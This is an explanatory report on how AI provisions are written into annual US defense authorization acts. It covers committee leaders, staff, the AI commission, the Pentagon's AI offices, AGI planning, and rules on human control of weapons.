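# The legislators and staff behind AI provisions in US defense authorization acts

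## Who writes the defense bill and how an AI section gets into it

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law in which the US Congress sets policy for the armed forces and authorizes the Pentagon's programs. An authorization creates a program or permits spending on it, but the money comes from a separate appropriations law, so a new AI office can exist in statute and still have no budget. Each act is named for a fiscal year, which starts on October 1 of the previous calendar year, so the FY2027 act is for the year that began in October 2026. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees write the bill. A chair from the majority party runs each committee, and the minority's senior member is called the ranking member.

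Since 2018, the annual defense bill has carried much of the federal law on artificial intelligence, mainly because it passes every year. The FY2026 act became law on December 18, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, the 65th year in a row that Congress has enacted one. Few other bills advance at all, so a member whose AI bill might wait years for floor time can add the same wording to the defense bill and have it in law by December. The bill's size also helps such provisions pass. The final FY2026 text ran to almost 3,100 pages, as Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA* (2025) reported, and few legislators will vote against a military pay raise because they dislike one section. Members therefore also use the bill for riders, provisions whose subject lies wholly or partly outside defense.

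### From a proposal to the chair's draft

An AI provision usually starts as a member's standalone bill or as a request from the Pentagon. The standalone bill rarely passes by itself, and its sponsor often doesn't expect it to. Introducing it puts wording on the record and attracts cosponsors, and the sponsor can later offer the same wording for the NDAA. Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025) gives an example from outside AI. The FY2026 text included language from a bill on joint technology development with Taiwan, which Representative Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, had sponsored with Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat. In such announcements, "language from" a bill can mean the whole bill or one paragraph of it.

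The Pentagon can also request provisions. Each year it sends Congress a set of legislative proposals, after the White House budget office clears them. The budget office can block a proposal before any legislator sees it, and the committees can ignore those that arrive. Congress and the Pentagon were on poor terms in 2026. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) described a year of public disagreements between them.

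Whoever starts a provision has to decide how binding to make it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its FY2027 bill includes AI provisions of nearly every strength. One of the weakest requires a briefing on AI-enabled detection of biological threats. A stronger one requires an assessment of whether personnel who rely on AI will lose essential fighting skills, and makes a named senior official responsible for it. Another goes further and orders the Pentagon to set up a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks with little supervision. The strongest would write the review process for autonomous weapons into statute. Hardly anyone objects to a briefing because it requires little work from the Pentagon, but a statutory duty draws objections from the department, contractors and sometimes the White House.

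The House committee can also put an instruction in the report that accompanies the bill instead of the bill itself. Such "directive report language" is not law, but the Pentagon normally complies because the same committee will write next year's bill. The Senate does not have to agree to it. A sponsor who wants information and does not need a legal duty will often do better with a paragraph in the report.

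The first public text in the House comes from the subcommittees. *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, from the House Armed Services Committee, includes the cyber and innovation subcommittee's part of the bill, which had three main AI sections. Section 1501 would create a program to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. Section 1512 would have the Pentagon's chief AI officer set up a framework for putting new AI models into use quickly. Section 1513 would require the department to update its policies on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Section 1501 is likely to last longer than the other two because it would amend title 10 of the US Code, the permanent body of military law. A free-standing instruction to write a framework or revise a policy has little further effect once the department has carried it out.

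A sponsor can put a modest pilot in one year's bill and enlarge it in the next. In the same document, Section 214 would expand an FY2026 act demonstration that monitors weapon systems in near real time, adding at least three weapon platforms and extending it to September 2028.

The committee chair then issues a draft, the "mark", which fills in what the subcommittees left out and settles most of the larger questions. A provision has its best chance in the mark, because opponents then need the votes to remove it, whereas a sponsor who offers it as an amendment needs the votes to add it. The chair and the committee's staff can also leave a proposal out of the mark without a vote, and its sponsor may never learn why. Two common reasons are technical. The proposal may require automatic spending, outside the yearly appropriations, without savings elsewhere to offset it, or it may cover a subject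 that belongs to another committee, such as trade or banking, without that committee's consent.

### Markup and the floor

The full committee amends the draft at the markup. The House committee does this in public, and the Senate committee does most of it behind closed doors. On June 4, 2026, the House committee dealt with about 900 amendments and approved the bill 44-12. The debate lasted 14 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14 hour debate* (2026), which is less than a minute per amendment. A committee can only work at that speed if staff have settled most of the amendments beforehand. The chair puts agreed amendments to the vote in large packages, and many sponsors withdraw theirs, sometimes in return for a promise of help later. The long arguments were about other matters. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved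 by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) described politically charged debates on the Iran war and other subjects.

So the sponsor of an AI amendment must choose whether to soften the text until both parties' staff accept it into a package or hold out for a recorded vote. A recorded vote draws attention, but the amendment may lose, and opponents will cite the defeat afterwards.

Members who do not sit on the committee can propose amendments on the floor. In the House, the Rules Committee, which the majority leadership controls, decides which amendments the chamber will consider. Most amendments that fail are stopped there, without a vote. In the Senate, amendments are usually added through the manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes that the committee's leaders offer together. The package generally goes through only if nobody objects, so any single senator has something close to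 a veto over an item in it.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its bill 18-9, a much narrower margin than the previous year's 26-1 vote, which is recorded in the committee's *Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. On July 14 a motion to begin Senate debate won 50 votes to 46 but failed because it needed 60. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) and Picon's *Democrats block NDAA with wind permitting language* (2026) both traced the Democrats' refusal to the war with Iran, a dispute unrelated to AI. Senators outside the committee who had AI amendments ready lost the ordinary chance to offer them.

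The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 to 212. According to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, seven Republicans voted no and six Democrats voted yes, and Republican leaders got the bill through with a plan to merge it later with a contested measure on voter eligibility.

| Date (2026) | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 13 | Introduction of H.R. 8800 in the House | Referral to committee |
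| June 4 | House committee markup | Approval, 44-12 |
| June | Senate committee markup | Approval, 18-9 |
| July 14 | Senate vote to begin debate | Failure, 50-46, with 60 needed |
| July 22 | House passage | Approval, 216-212 |
| December 3 | Senate leader's motion to advance a shell bill | First vote due December 7 |

### The negotiation and the final votes

House and Senate negotiators write the identical text that both chambers must pass. They can do this in a formal conference committee, but in most recent years the leaders of the two committees and their staffs have negotiated informally. The four people who matter most are Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the Senate chair and ranking member, and Mike Rogers of Alabama and Adam Smith of Washington, who hold the same posts in the House. Lobbyists know this, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce addressed its *Letter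 to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), published in October, to these four by name.

Negotiators can write the final bill even if the Senate hasn't passed its own version. It didn't pass one in 2022 or 2024, so they worked from the committee's text and a package of agreed amendments. The FY2027 talks had a similar starting point. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) had to compare a House-passed bill with a Senate committee bill in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*.

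A provision with a counterpart in the other chamber is in a strong position because the negotiators then argue about its wording. In FY2027, for example, the House subcommittee proposed an AI incident reporting program and the Senate committee proposed a central repository of AI incidents. When only one chamber has a provision, its negotiators must persuade the other side to accept it, usually in exchange for something. Negotiators drop many provisions at this stage without a vote. The explanatory statement that accompanies the final text usually lists them, sometimes with a sentence of explanation, so it is the first document to check when a provision that passed one chamber has disappeared.

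Party leaders, the chairs of other committees and the White House all intervene at this stage. The president can threaten a veto, but a friendly Congress may give him much of what he wants without a threat. The House Armed Services Committee advertised in *The FY26 NDAA*, its summary of the final text, that the act codified all or parts of 15 of President Trump's executive orders. Tracing the origin of a section in a recent act therefore means checking executive orders as well as members' bills.

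After the negotiation, each chamber votes once on the whole text, so sponsors can no longer improve a provision and opponents can hardly ever remove one. The bill can still fail to pass, and in December 2026 its passage was uncertain. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that on December 3 Senate Majority Leader John Thune moved to advance a shell bill that could combine the NDAA with stopgap funding for the government, which was due to run out on December 11. Thune said the defense bill had "come together" and needed a vehicle. House Republican leaders preferred to pass the stopgap alone and perhaps take up the NDAA in a separate package a week later, according to a Politico report relayed on December 7 in Political Wire's *Thune Eyes ‘Megadeal’ as Shutdown Looms* (2026). Negotiators had ended that weekend without a deal.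 Cohen (2026), in *BGOV Budget*, expected the NDAA text that Monday and a procedural vote that evening on the vehicle, H.R. 2913. A reader who follows only H.R. 8800 could therefore miss the law when it passes.

### The four leaders and the AI subcommittees

All four leaders want the Pentagon to buy technology faster. In a joint statement on the FY2026 agreement, reported by MeriTalk, they praised "the most significant acquisition reforms in a generation". The agreement followed a defense purchasing bill from each chamber. Wicker introduced the FORGED Act in December 2024, and Rogers and Smith introduced the SPEED Act in June 2025.

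The committees' AI texts are a better guide to the bargain than to any one leader's opinion. The FY2027 summary from Wicker and Reed's Senate committee presents new technology as a way to keep an edge over China and other rivals. Its AI items call for both speed, with AI agents "at scale and speed", and control, with security standards for those agents and rules on human judgment for weapons. Twenty-seven senators voted on that bill, a third of them against it, and a given line shouldn't be credited to Wicker or to Reed without other evidence. The House text similarly combines rapid deployment with incident reporting. Smith's name appears beside Rogers's at the head of H.R. 8800, which Bill Sponsor's *H. R. 8800* (2026) reproduces, but the two leaders customarily introduce the bill together before the committee has filled it in, so this tells us very little about what Smith thinks of section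 1512. Rogers told the House in July, before final passage, that the bill was "just a single step in a long process", which suggests he expected to trade some of it away.

Below the leaders, two subcommittees do most of the AI work. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, chairs the House Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, is its ranking member. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, chairs the Senate Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and has led his party there since the committee created it in 2017.

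Rounds's clearest contribution to AI law came in 2023, when his party was in the minority and he joined Chuck Schumer, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young in sponsoring an AI amendment to the FY2024 bill. The act includes two of the amendment's ideas: a "bug bounty" program, which pays outside researchers to find flaws in AI models that the Pentagon uses, and a study of how vulnerable military AI applications are to attack. Credit is hard to divide among the sponsors. Rounds was the senior Republican on the relevant subcommittee, but the amendment was also sure to get attention because Schumer was majority leader.

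The November 2026 elections will change who holds these posts. Democrats won the House, and Hakeem Jeffries is the presumptive speaker from January 3, 2027. By custom the ranking member moves up, which puts Smith in line to chair the House committee, as he did from 2019 to 2022. Rogers has been its top Republican for three terms, the limit under his party's rules, so he would need a waiver to serve as ranking member. Bacon did not run again, so someone else will take his subcommittee seat. In the Senate, the same custom gives the chair to Wicker under a Republican majority and to Reed under a Democratic one. Democratic staff will write the House's first draft of the FY2028 bill.

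### Staff and fellows

Professional staff, the committees' permanent employees, do most of the writing. Each covers a portfolio, such as cyber policy or research programs, and often keeps it for years. In winter and spring they meet Pentagon officials, companies and advocates, review members' proposals, and decide which to recommend to the chair or ranking member. A staff member who thinks a provision is unworkable can usually stop it by not recommending it. Attorneys in each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel turn the chosen ideas into statutory language. During the House-Senate negotiation, staff from both committees compare the two texts section by section, settle what they can, and refer only the remaining disagreements to the four committee leaders. After enactment, committee staff press the Pentagon for the required reports and briefings.

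Staff in members' own offices have a narrower job. They develop the member's proposals, find cosponsors and persuade the committee's staff to take the text. Congressional fellows often help them. Fellows work in the office temporarily, typically for about a year, and are paid not by Congress but by a scientific society, a foundation-funded program or their own agency, which may be one of the armed services. Many know more about AI than anyone else in the office. Fellows draft amendments, write hearing questions and brief the member. They have no vote or formal authority, and their text goes through the committee's staff like everyone else's.

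Public records rarely show who wrote a provision. In the House subcommittee's FY2027 text, sections carry log numbers instead of names. Section 212, on the Defense Innovation Unit, is "Log 84931". Committee and floor amendments do carry their sponsors' names, but the safest place for a provision is the chair's mark, where authorship is hardest to prove. Legislators who want both results and recognition therefore face a trade-off. For staff and fellows, there is usually no record beyond a thank-you in a speech or a line in someone's later biography.

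## Creating AI institutions through the bill, 2018 to 2022

Between 2018 and 2022, Congress used the NDAA to create AI institutions. It gave the Pentagon orders about its organization, set up a commission whose staff drafted provisions for later acts, and attached whole bills from committees that don't handle defense.

### Section 238 and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

Section 238 of the FY2019 act required the Secretary of Defense to coordinate the department's scattered AI projects and put the results into use. The secretary had a year to name a senior official to lead this work. Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018) lists a strategic plan and contact with companies and universities among the official's duties. The section also required a study of AI's future in the department and defined AI in law.

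Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon's first central AI office, by memo on June 27, 2018. The president signed the act nearly seven weeks later, so section 238 did not create the center. According to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018), the JAIC would oversee almost all AI work in the armed services and defense agencies, except projects under $15 million, and report to the chief information officer, Dana Deasy. GovAI's *JAIC* traces the idea to October 2016, when the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, recommended a central organization for applied AI research. Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Defense Establishes Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* (2018) notes that the Pentagon also delivered an AI strategy to Congress in June 2018.

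| Date (2018) | Event |
|---|---|
| March 20 | Elise Stefanik introduces H.R. 5356, a bill for an AI commission |
| June 18 | The Senate passes its NDAA, with the draft of section 238 |
| June 27 | Shanahan's memo sets up the JAIC |
| July 26 | The House passes the final NDAA, 359-54 |
| August 1 | The Senate passes the final NDAA, 87-10 |
| August 13 | President Trump signs it |

The Pentagon may still have been responding to Congress, since both chambers' AI sections were public before the memo and Pentagon officials follow the bill closely. At a December hearing, printed as the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019), Deasy said the JAIC's formation had "dovetailed" with section 238, a description that leaves open who acted first.

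The law mainly added durability, because a deputy secretary can cancel a predecessor's memo but only Congress can repeal a statute. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, found that section 238 fit well with the JAIC but had a broader research mandate, including a comprehensive review of the department's earlier work.

Congress got less say over who would be in charge than its committees had wanted. The House subcommittee's text, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 5515—FY19 National Defense* (2018), would have had the under secretary for research and engineering set up an AI policy and oversight council. The Senate version, then numbered section 226, had the same title as the final section and much of its content, but it gave the Pentagon only 180 days to name the official in charge and didn't specify which official. Only the Senate Armed Services Committee's report did that, describing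 the provision as a duty of the same under secretary. Shanahan then gave the JAIC to the chief information officer instead, and the Pentagon could keep that arrangement because the final section still left the choice to the secretary.

The division of labor between the two offices remained a problem, and Jim Langevin of Rhode Island, the subcommittee's top Democrat, asked about it at the December hearing. The JAIC then had nearly 30 people. The RAND Corporation, which did the study required by section 238, concluded in 2019 that the Pentagon had not given the center the visibility, authority or resources to do its job. Congress kept adding to the original order. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 2500—FY20 National Defense* (2019) proposed a twice-yearly report on the JAIC and a strategy for AI education, and both became law. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the JAIC into its Chief Digital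 and Artificial Intelligence Office.

The definition has lasted longer than the office. It describes AI in five alternative ways, and a system needs to fit only one:

- a system that performs tasks in unpredictable conditions without significant human oversight, or that learns from data
- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, communication or physical action
- a system designed to think or act like a human
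- a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed "to approximate a cognitive task"
- a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals

The fourth item is broad enough to cover ordinary statistical software. A 2020 executive order on civilian agencies' use of AI still adopted the definition, as did White House budget office guidance under both Biden and Trump. Agencies reuse it largely because it is already in law and they don't have to argue over a new one.

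The act's definition of artificial intelligence probably came from the House. The Senate's section 226 had no definition, whereas Stefanik's H.R. 5356, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018), has the same five items in nearly the same words as the enacted version on Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* page. A very similar list had already appeared in the FUTURE of AI Act, a December 2017 bill from Senator Maria Cantwell and Representative John Delaney.

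Most of the credit for the rest of section 238 belongs to the Senate side, but it's hard to assign to any one person. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, led the Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. In her June 2018 floor speech, *National Defense Authorization Bill*, Ernst (2018) said they had worked for more AI funding, but she didn't claim credit for section 226. The committee's report explains the section in two sentences and names no author. On the House side, the hearing record lists Eric Snelgrove and Lindsay Kavanaugh as the subcommittee's professional staff and Jamie Jackson as deputy general counsel. This shows that they covered the subject, but not that they wrote section 238.

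Heinrich's role is clearer a year later. His Armed Forces Digital Advantage Act, introduced in May 2019, proposed a military career track for computer scientists. According to his office's *Highlights FY20 National Defense Authorization Act*, the Senate committee adopted it as his amendment. A press document from a senator's own office is weak evidence of influence, but the numbered bill predates the markup and can be compared with the result.

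### Stefanik's commission

Stefanik, a New York Republican, chaired the House subcommittee on emerging threats when she introduced H.R. 5356. The bill proposed an independent commission to review AI's importance for national security, including competition with other countries, research, the workforce, military risk and ethics. BillTrack50 (2018) lists eight cosponsors from both parties, including Langevin and Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat. The House referred the bill to five committees, any of which could have delayed it. Ernst and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, sponsored a Senate bill for the same commission. LegiScan's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018) records that the Senate bill died in the Commerce Committee. Congress created the commission in section 1051 of the FY2019 act.

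The final act kept the $10 million budget from Stefanik's bill but changed the appointments. Her bill called for 11 members, three named by the Secretary of Defense and eight by the leaders of the two Armed Services Committees. Edwards (2018) reported in *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission* that the final commission had 15. The Secretary of Defense named two and the Secretary of Commerce one. The chairs and ranking members of six committees each named one: both Armed Services Committees, both Intelligence Committees, Senate Commerce, and House Energy and Commerce. The extra seats were probably needed to secure agreement, since they gave leaders of the commerce committees a say in appointing a body that might otherwise have intruded on their jurisdiction.

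Stefanik has an unusually good claim to credit for the commission. Her bill predates the committee's markup, and much of its wording survived. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) identified her as the key lawmaker behind the commission. At the December hearing, Langevin, a member of the other party, also credited her leadership.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) chose Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as chair and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, as vice chair. Its members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google, along with former government officials and people from research institutes and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Ylli Bajraktari, who had worked at the Pentagon and the National Security Council, ran the staff.

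The NSCAI staff's most effective practice was to supply draft legislation along with advice. Many commissions leave Congress to work out how to act on their reports. NSCAI issued recommendations throughout 2020, starting in March, while the committees were still writing the FY2021 bill. Its final report, in March 2021, ran to more than 700 pages and included an appendix of draft statutory text. A committee staff member with hundreds of proposals to review could start from that text instead of an abstract recommendation. The commission's sponsors Stefanik and Langevin also both sat on the House Armed Services Committee.

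In March 2020 NSCAI proposed that the JAIC's director report directly to the Secretary of Defense, because the center was too low in the hierarchy to influence the armed services. Section 232 of the FY2021 act moved the center up, but only to the level of reporting to the deputy secretary. Section 808 of the same act gave the JAIC its own contracting authority, up to $75 million a year. Congress weakened another proposal more. NSCAI wanted a committee of top defense and intelligence officials to steer work on emerging technology, but section 236 only allows the Secretary of Defense to establish a steering committee. The commission repeated this proposal in its final report.

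Counts of adopted NSCAI recommendations can mislead because they treat provisions with very different force as equal. The FY2021 act adopted at least two, moving the JAIC in section 232 and allowing, but not requiring, a committee in section 236. Counts also depend on which version of the bill they cover. Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC’s FY ‘22 NDAA* credits Langevin and Stefanik with nearly a dozen amendments that came directly from NSCAI, on matters such as contracting methods and readiness goals, but it covers the House committee's version of the FY2022 bill, before the negotiation with the Senate.

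Congress also required the Pentagon to account for the advice it had not taken. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes required reports and briefings on NSCAI's recommendations to the department, including the money spent on each resulting activity. These give committee staff a reason to keep raising the recommendations.

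The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private organization that Bajraktari leads. It has continued to send proposals to Congress.

### Industry ties and secrecy

Critics objected that NSCAI let technology companies help write the government's AI policy. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google sold cloud services to the Pentagon or wanted to, and the commission recommended far more federal spending on AI, including $32 billion a year for non-defense research by 2026. In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chair. His spokesperson replied that he had followed the disclosure rules, although the disclosures went only to the government.

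The commission's industry members had a conflict of interest, regardless of why they were appointed. The best defense of choosing them is that a few companies had much of the country's expertise in advanced AI in 2018, and that leaders of both parties in Congress chose most of the commissioners. The draft text is public, so readers can judge each recommendation individually. Some, such as moving the JAIC up the hierarchy, have no obvious benefit for any one company.

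The commission's early secrecy is harder to defend. It met in private and resisted requests for its records. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued in September 2019. Government lawyers argued that the commission was not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled against them in December 2019, relying on section 1051, which makes the commission an "independent establishment" of the federal government, a phrase from Stefanik's original bill. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, which must hold open meetings. McFadden rejected that argument in June 2020, and the commission opened its later meetings. By then it had sent Congress its first proposals for the FY2021 bill.

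### The Future of Defense Task Force

A House Armed Services Committee task force was working on similar questions at the same time. Moulton and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who later sponsored chip export bills, led the task force, which had four members from each party. The Future of Defense Task Force (2020) compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and recommended changes to how the Pentagon buys weapons. Every major acquisition program would have to consider at least one AI or autonomous alternative before it received funding, all new programs would have to be "AI-ready", and the Pentagon would get more power to evaluate mature technologies. The report also recommended that the United States lead negotiations for a global AI treaty, modeled on the Geneva Conventions and the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons.

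Moulton and Banks assessed the results themselves in March 2022. The Future of Defense Task Force (2022) judged that 14 of its 55 detailed recommendations, none of them about AI, had been fully or nearly fully implemented. Another 34 had been started or had made partial progress, and seven had made no progress.

| AI recommendation | The task force's grade | Evidence it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Consider an AI alternative in every major program | Starting | FY2022 section 246, a report on autonomy in major weapon systems |
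| Make all new major programs AI-ready | None | No proposal in Congress to require it |
| Expand powers to evaluate mature technology | Partial | FY2022 section 836, on recruiting software experts |
| Create a global AI treaty | Starting | Pentagon ethics principles, EU rules and a UNESCO resolution |

Even these grades are generous. Section 246 required a report instead of imposing the proposed condition on funding, and the treaty got credit for a non-binding resolution by UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, which the United States had left in 2018.

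All the task force's members sat on the committee that writes the House bill, an advantage NSCAI lacked. The task force still did worse on AI, partly because it asked for more. A rule for every major program would have burdened the whole weapons-buying system, and the committee had no power to deliver a treaty, because the president negotiates treaties. The form of the advice probably mattered too. The task force's AI recommendations are a sentence or two each, so somebody still had to turn them into law, settle the exceptions and defend the result to the Pentagon. NSCAI's staff had done much of that work before the committees met.

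### Whole bills from other committees

Trump vetoed the FY2021 act over unrelated matters, and Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021. Two large technology laws that had little to do with the armed forces passed with it.

Division E of the act is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, introduced it in March 2020 with Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the committee's senior Republican. Because the two led the committee with jurisdiction over the bill, it avoided the usual jurisdictional objection to riders. The House added it to its version of the NDAA that summer. Division E also includes a task force on a national AI research resource, a plan to give academic researchers computing power and data, which came from a separate bill by Representative Anna Eshoo and Senators Rob Portman and Heinrich.

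The act set up a coordinating office in the White House and an outside advisory committee. It directed the National Science Foundation to support AI research institutes and authorized about $4.8 billion for the foundation's AI work over five years. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in January 2023. Though voluntary, the framework has been influential. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, offered a legal defense to companies that followed it. The research resource moved more slowly, with a plan in 2023 and a pilot in 2024.

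Title XCIX, the CHIPS for America Act, shows that an authorization can create programs but cannot fund them. Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the act in June 2020, and Representatives Michael McCaul and Doris Matsui introduced the House bill. In July the Senate voted 96-4 to add a version to the NDAA. The enacted title created a Commerce Department grant program for semiconductor factories, a national research center, and other programs for chip technology. It left out the original bill's tax credit and provided no money for the programs.

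The NDAA enacted in January 2021 created a Commerce Department grant program for chip factories but provided no money for it. Funding came 19 months later, when the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 supplied about $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for manufacturing incentives, and created a 25 percent tax credit. The department announced its first award in December 2023, almost three years after the NDAA. The NDAA still mattered because its sponsors had already settled the program's design and could focus on funding in the next debate.

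The Advancing American AI Act needed much less money. Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, introduced it in 2021 with Portman, an Ohio Republican and the committee's ranking member. Portman was retiring, so the FY2023 NDAA, signed in December 2022, was nearly his last chance to pass it. The act requires federal agencies to keep inventories of how they use AI and directs the White House budget office to ensure that AI contracts protect privacy and civil rights. It uses section 238's definition of AI and requires the budget office to consider NSCAI's advice on responsible AI when writing guidance for agencies.

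Trump had already required AI inventories by executive order in 2020, so the Portman-Peters act, like section 238, partly wrote an existing policy into law. By December 2024 agencies had listed more than 1,700 uses of AI. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the inventories continued, and that April his budget office cited the act in its new AI guidance as a reason to keep them.

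## Directing the Pentagon's own AI: its AI office, AGI planning and human control of weapons

Congress's AI provisions for the Pentagon vary in strength. The weakest require reports, and the strongest set rules of conduct that the department must follow whatever the secretary prefers. A required notice is somewhat stronger than a report because a particular decision triggers it, so legislators learn of the decision soon after it is made. Congress can also order named officials to form a committee, which makes senior people spend time on a subject they might otherwise neglect.

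Changing one verb can move a provision up this scale. Section 1532 of the FY2026 act restricts the Pentagon's use of certain foreign AI, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One paragraph requires the department only to "consider issuing" further guidance. Section 1651 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate committee's FY2027 defense bill, would change those words to "issue" and add ten more Chinese companies by name.

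### The chief AI office and the model assessment team

Many of these orders go to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the JAIC's successor. Section 1554 of the FY2023 act had Cyber Command and the chief information officer work with the CDAO on a five-year plan for AI in cyber operations. Section 1521 of the FY2024 act gave the head of the CDAO authority over the department's data and created a council to help govern it, and section 1542 assigned the office the bug bounty program for AI models. Section 1533 of the FY2025 act required a plan to budget for the data that AI programs need.

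The FY2027 U.S. Senate bill builds on that budgeting rule. Section 1644 would have the CDAO forecast demand for AI across the department, using measures such as computing use and the amount of text that models process. Section 1646 would require the office to tell the committees within 30 days when it changes its plans for which models to offer on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform.

Section 1533 of the FY2026 act, unrelated to the FY2025 section with the same number, goes further than any of the earlier orders. It requires a team under the head of the CDAO to write a standard method for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. The method must cover several areas, including performance, testing, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The team must also write guidelines for future purchases and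 sort uses of AI by risk. Congress set no minimum level of performance, so the department will choose its own.

The department must then assess its "major" AI systems, those with at least 500 users a year, excluding systems used only for research or testing. A targeting tool with 40 expert users could therefore be exempt from the assessment deadline, although its failure might do far more harm than the failure of an office chatbot with thousands of users. Basumallik and colleagues raise a similar objection and recommend that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess systems outside the definition.

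They also worry about the pace. The method is due 18 months after the act became law, and developers release new models many times a year. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review its purchasing procedures within 120 days so that it could adopt the newest models quickly. The department may therefore decide how it buys AI before the team finishes its guidelines. Section 1533 does let Congress follow the work, by requiring the department to brief the defense committees within 30 days of each main milestone.

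| Deadline | Model assessment team (section 1533) | AI Futures Steering Committee (section 1535) |
|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2026 | | Set up the committee |
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the team | |
| January 1, 2027 | Name leads for specialized areas | |
| January 31, 2027 | | Report to Congress |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the assessment method | |
| December 31, 2027 | | Committee ends |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing major systems | |
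| December 31, 2030 | Team ends | |

### The steering committee on AGI

Section 1535 of the FY2026 act requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. According to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, the other members include the armed services' vice chiefs, several under secretaries and the head of the CDAO.

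The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. Because the policy covers any system beyond the current best, the duty applies whether or not AGI is near. The committee must also analyze which technologies could lead to AGI, how advanced AI would affect military operations, and how people could override it. Finally, it must assess how adversaries are pursuing AGI and how the United States could defend itself.

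These are large tasks for a body with no staff or budget of its own. The law requires it to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues think its members, who are among the busiest people in the Pentagon, may pass the work to subordinates who can draft a report but can't settle disagreements between the armed services. The committee continues for 11 months after the report is due, but Congress didn't require it to produce anything more in that time.

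It is unclear whether the committee has met. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30, 2026 that the Pentagon had set it up, though the law doesn't require the department to announce this. Jim Banks, now an Indiana senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March to request a staff briefing within 60 days on plans for the committee. He suggested that it look at AI competition with China. The letter has no legal force, but the law gives the committee so few duties that one persistent senator could significantly affect how seriously the Pentagon takes it.

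The letter doesn't show that Banks wrote section 1535. DefenseScoop attributed the compromise text to House and Senate negotiators and named no sponsor.

### Human control of weapons before 2026

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military uses force. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, explains that people must make the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. They don't have to approve each shot. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed services use it. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

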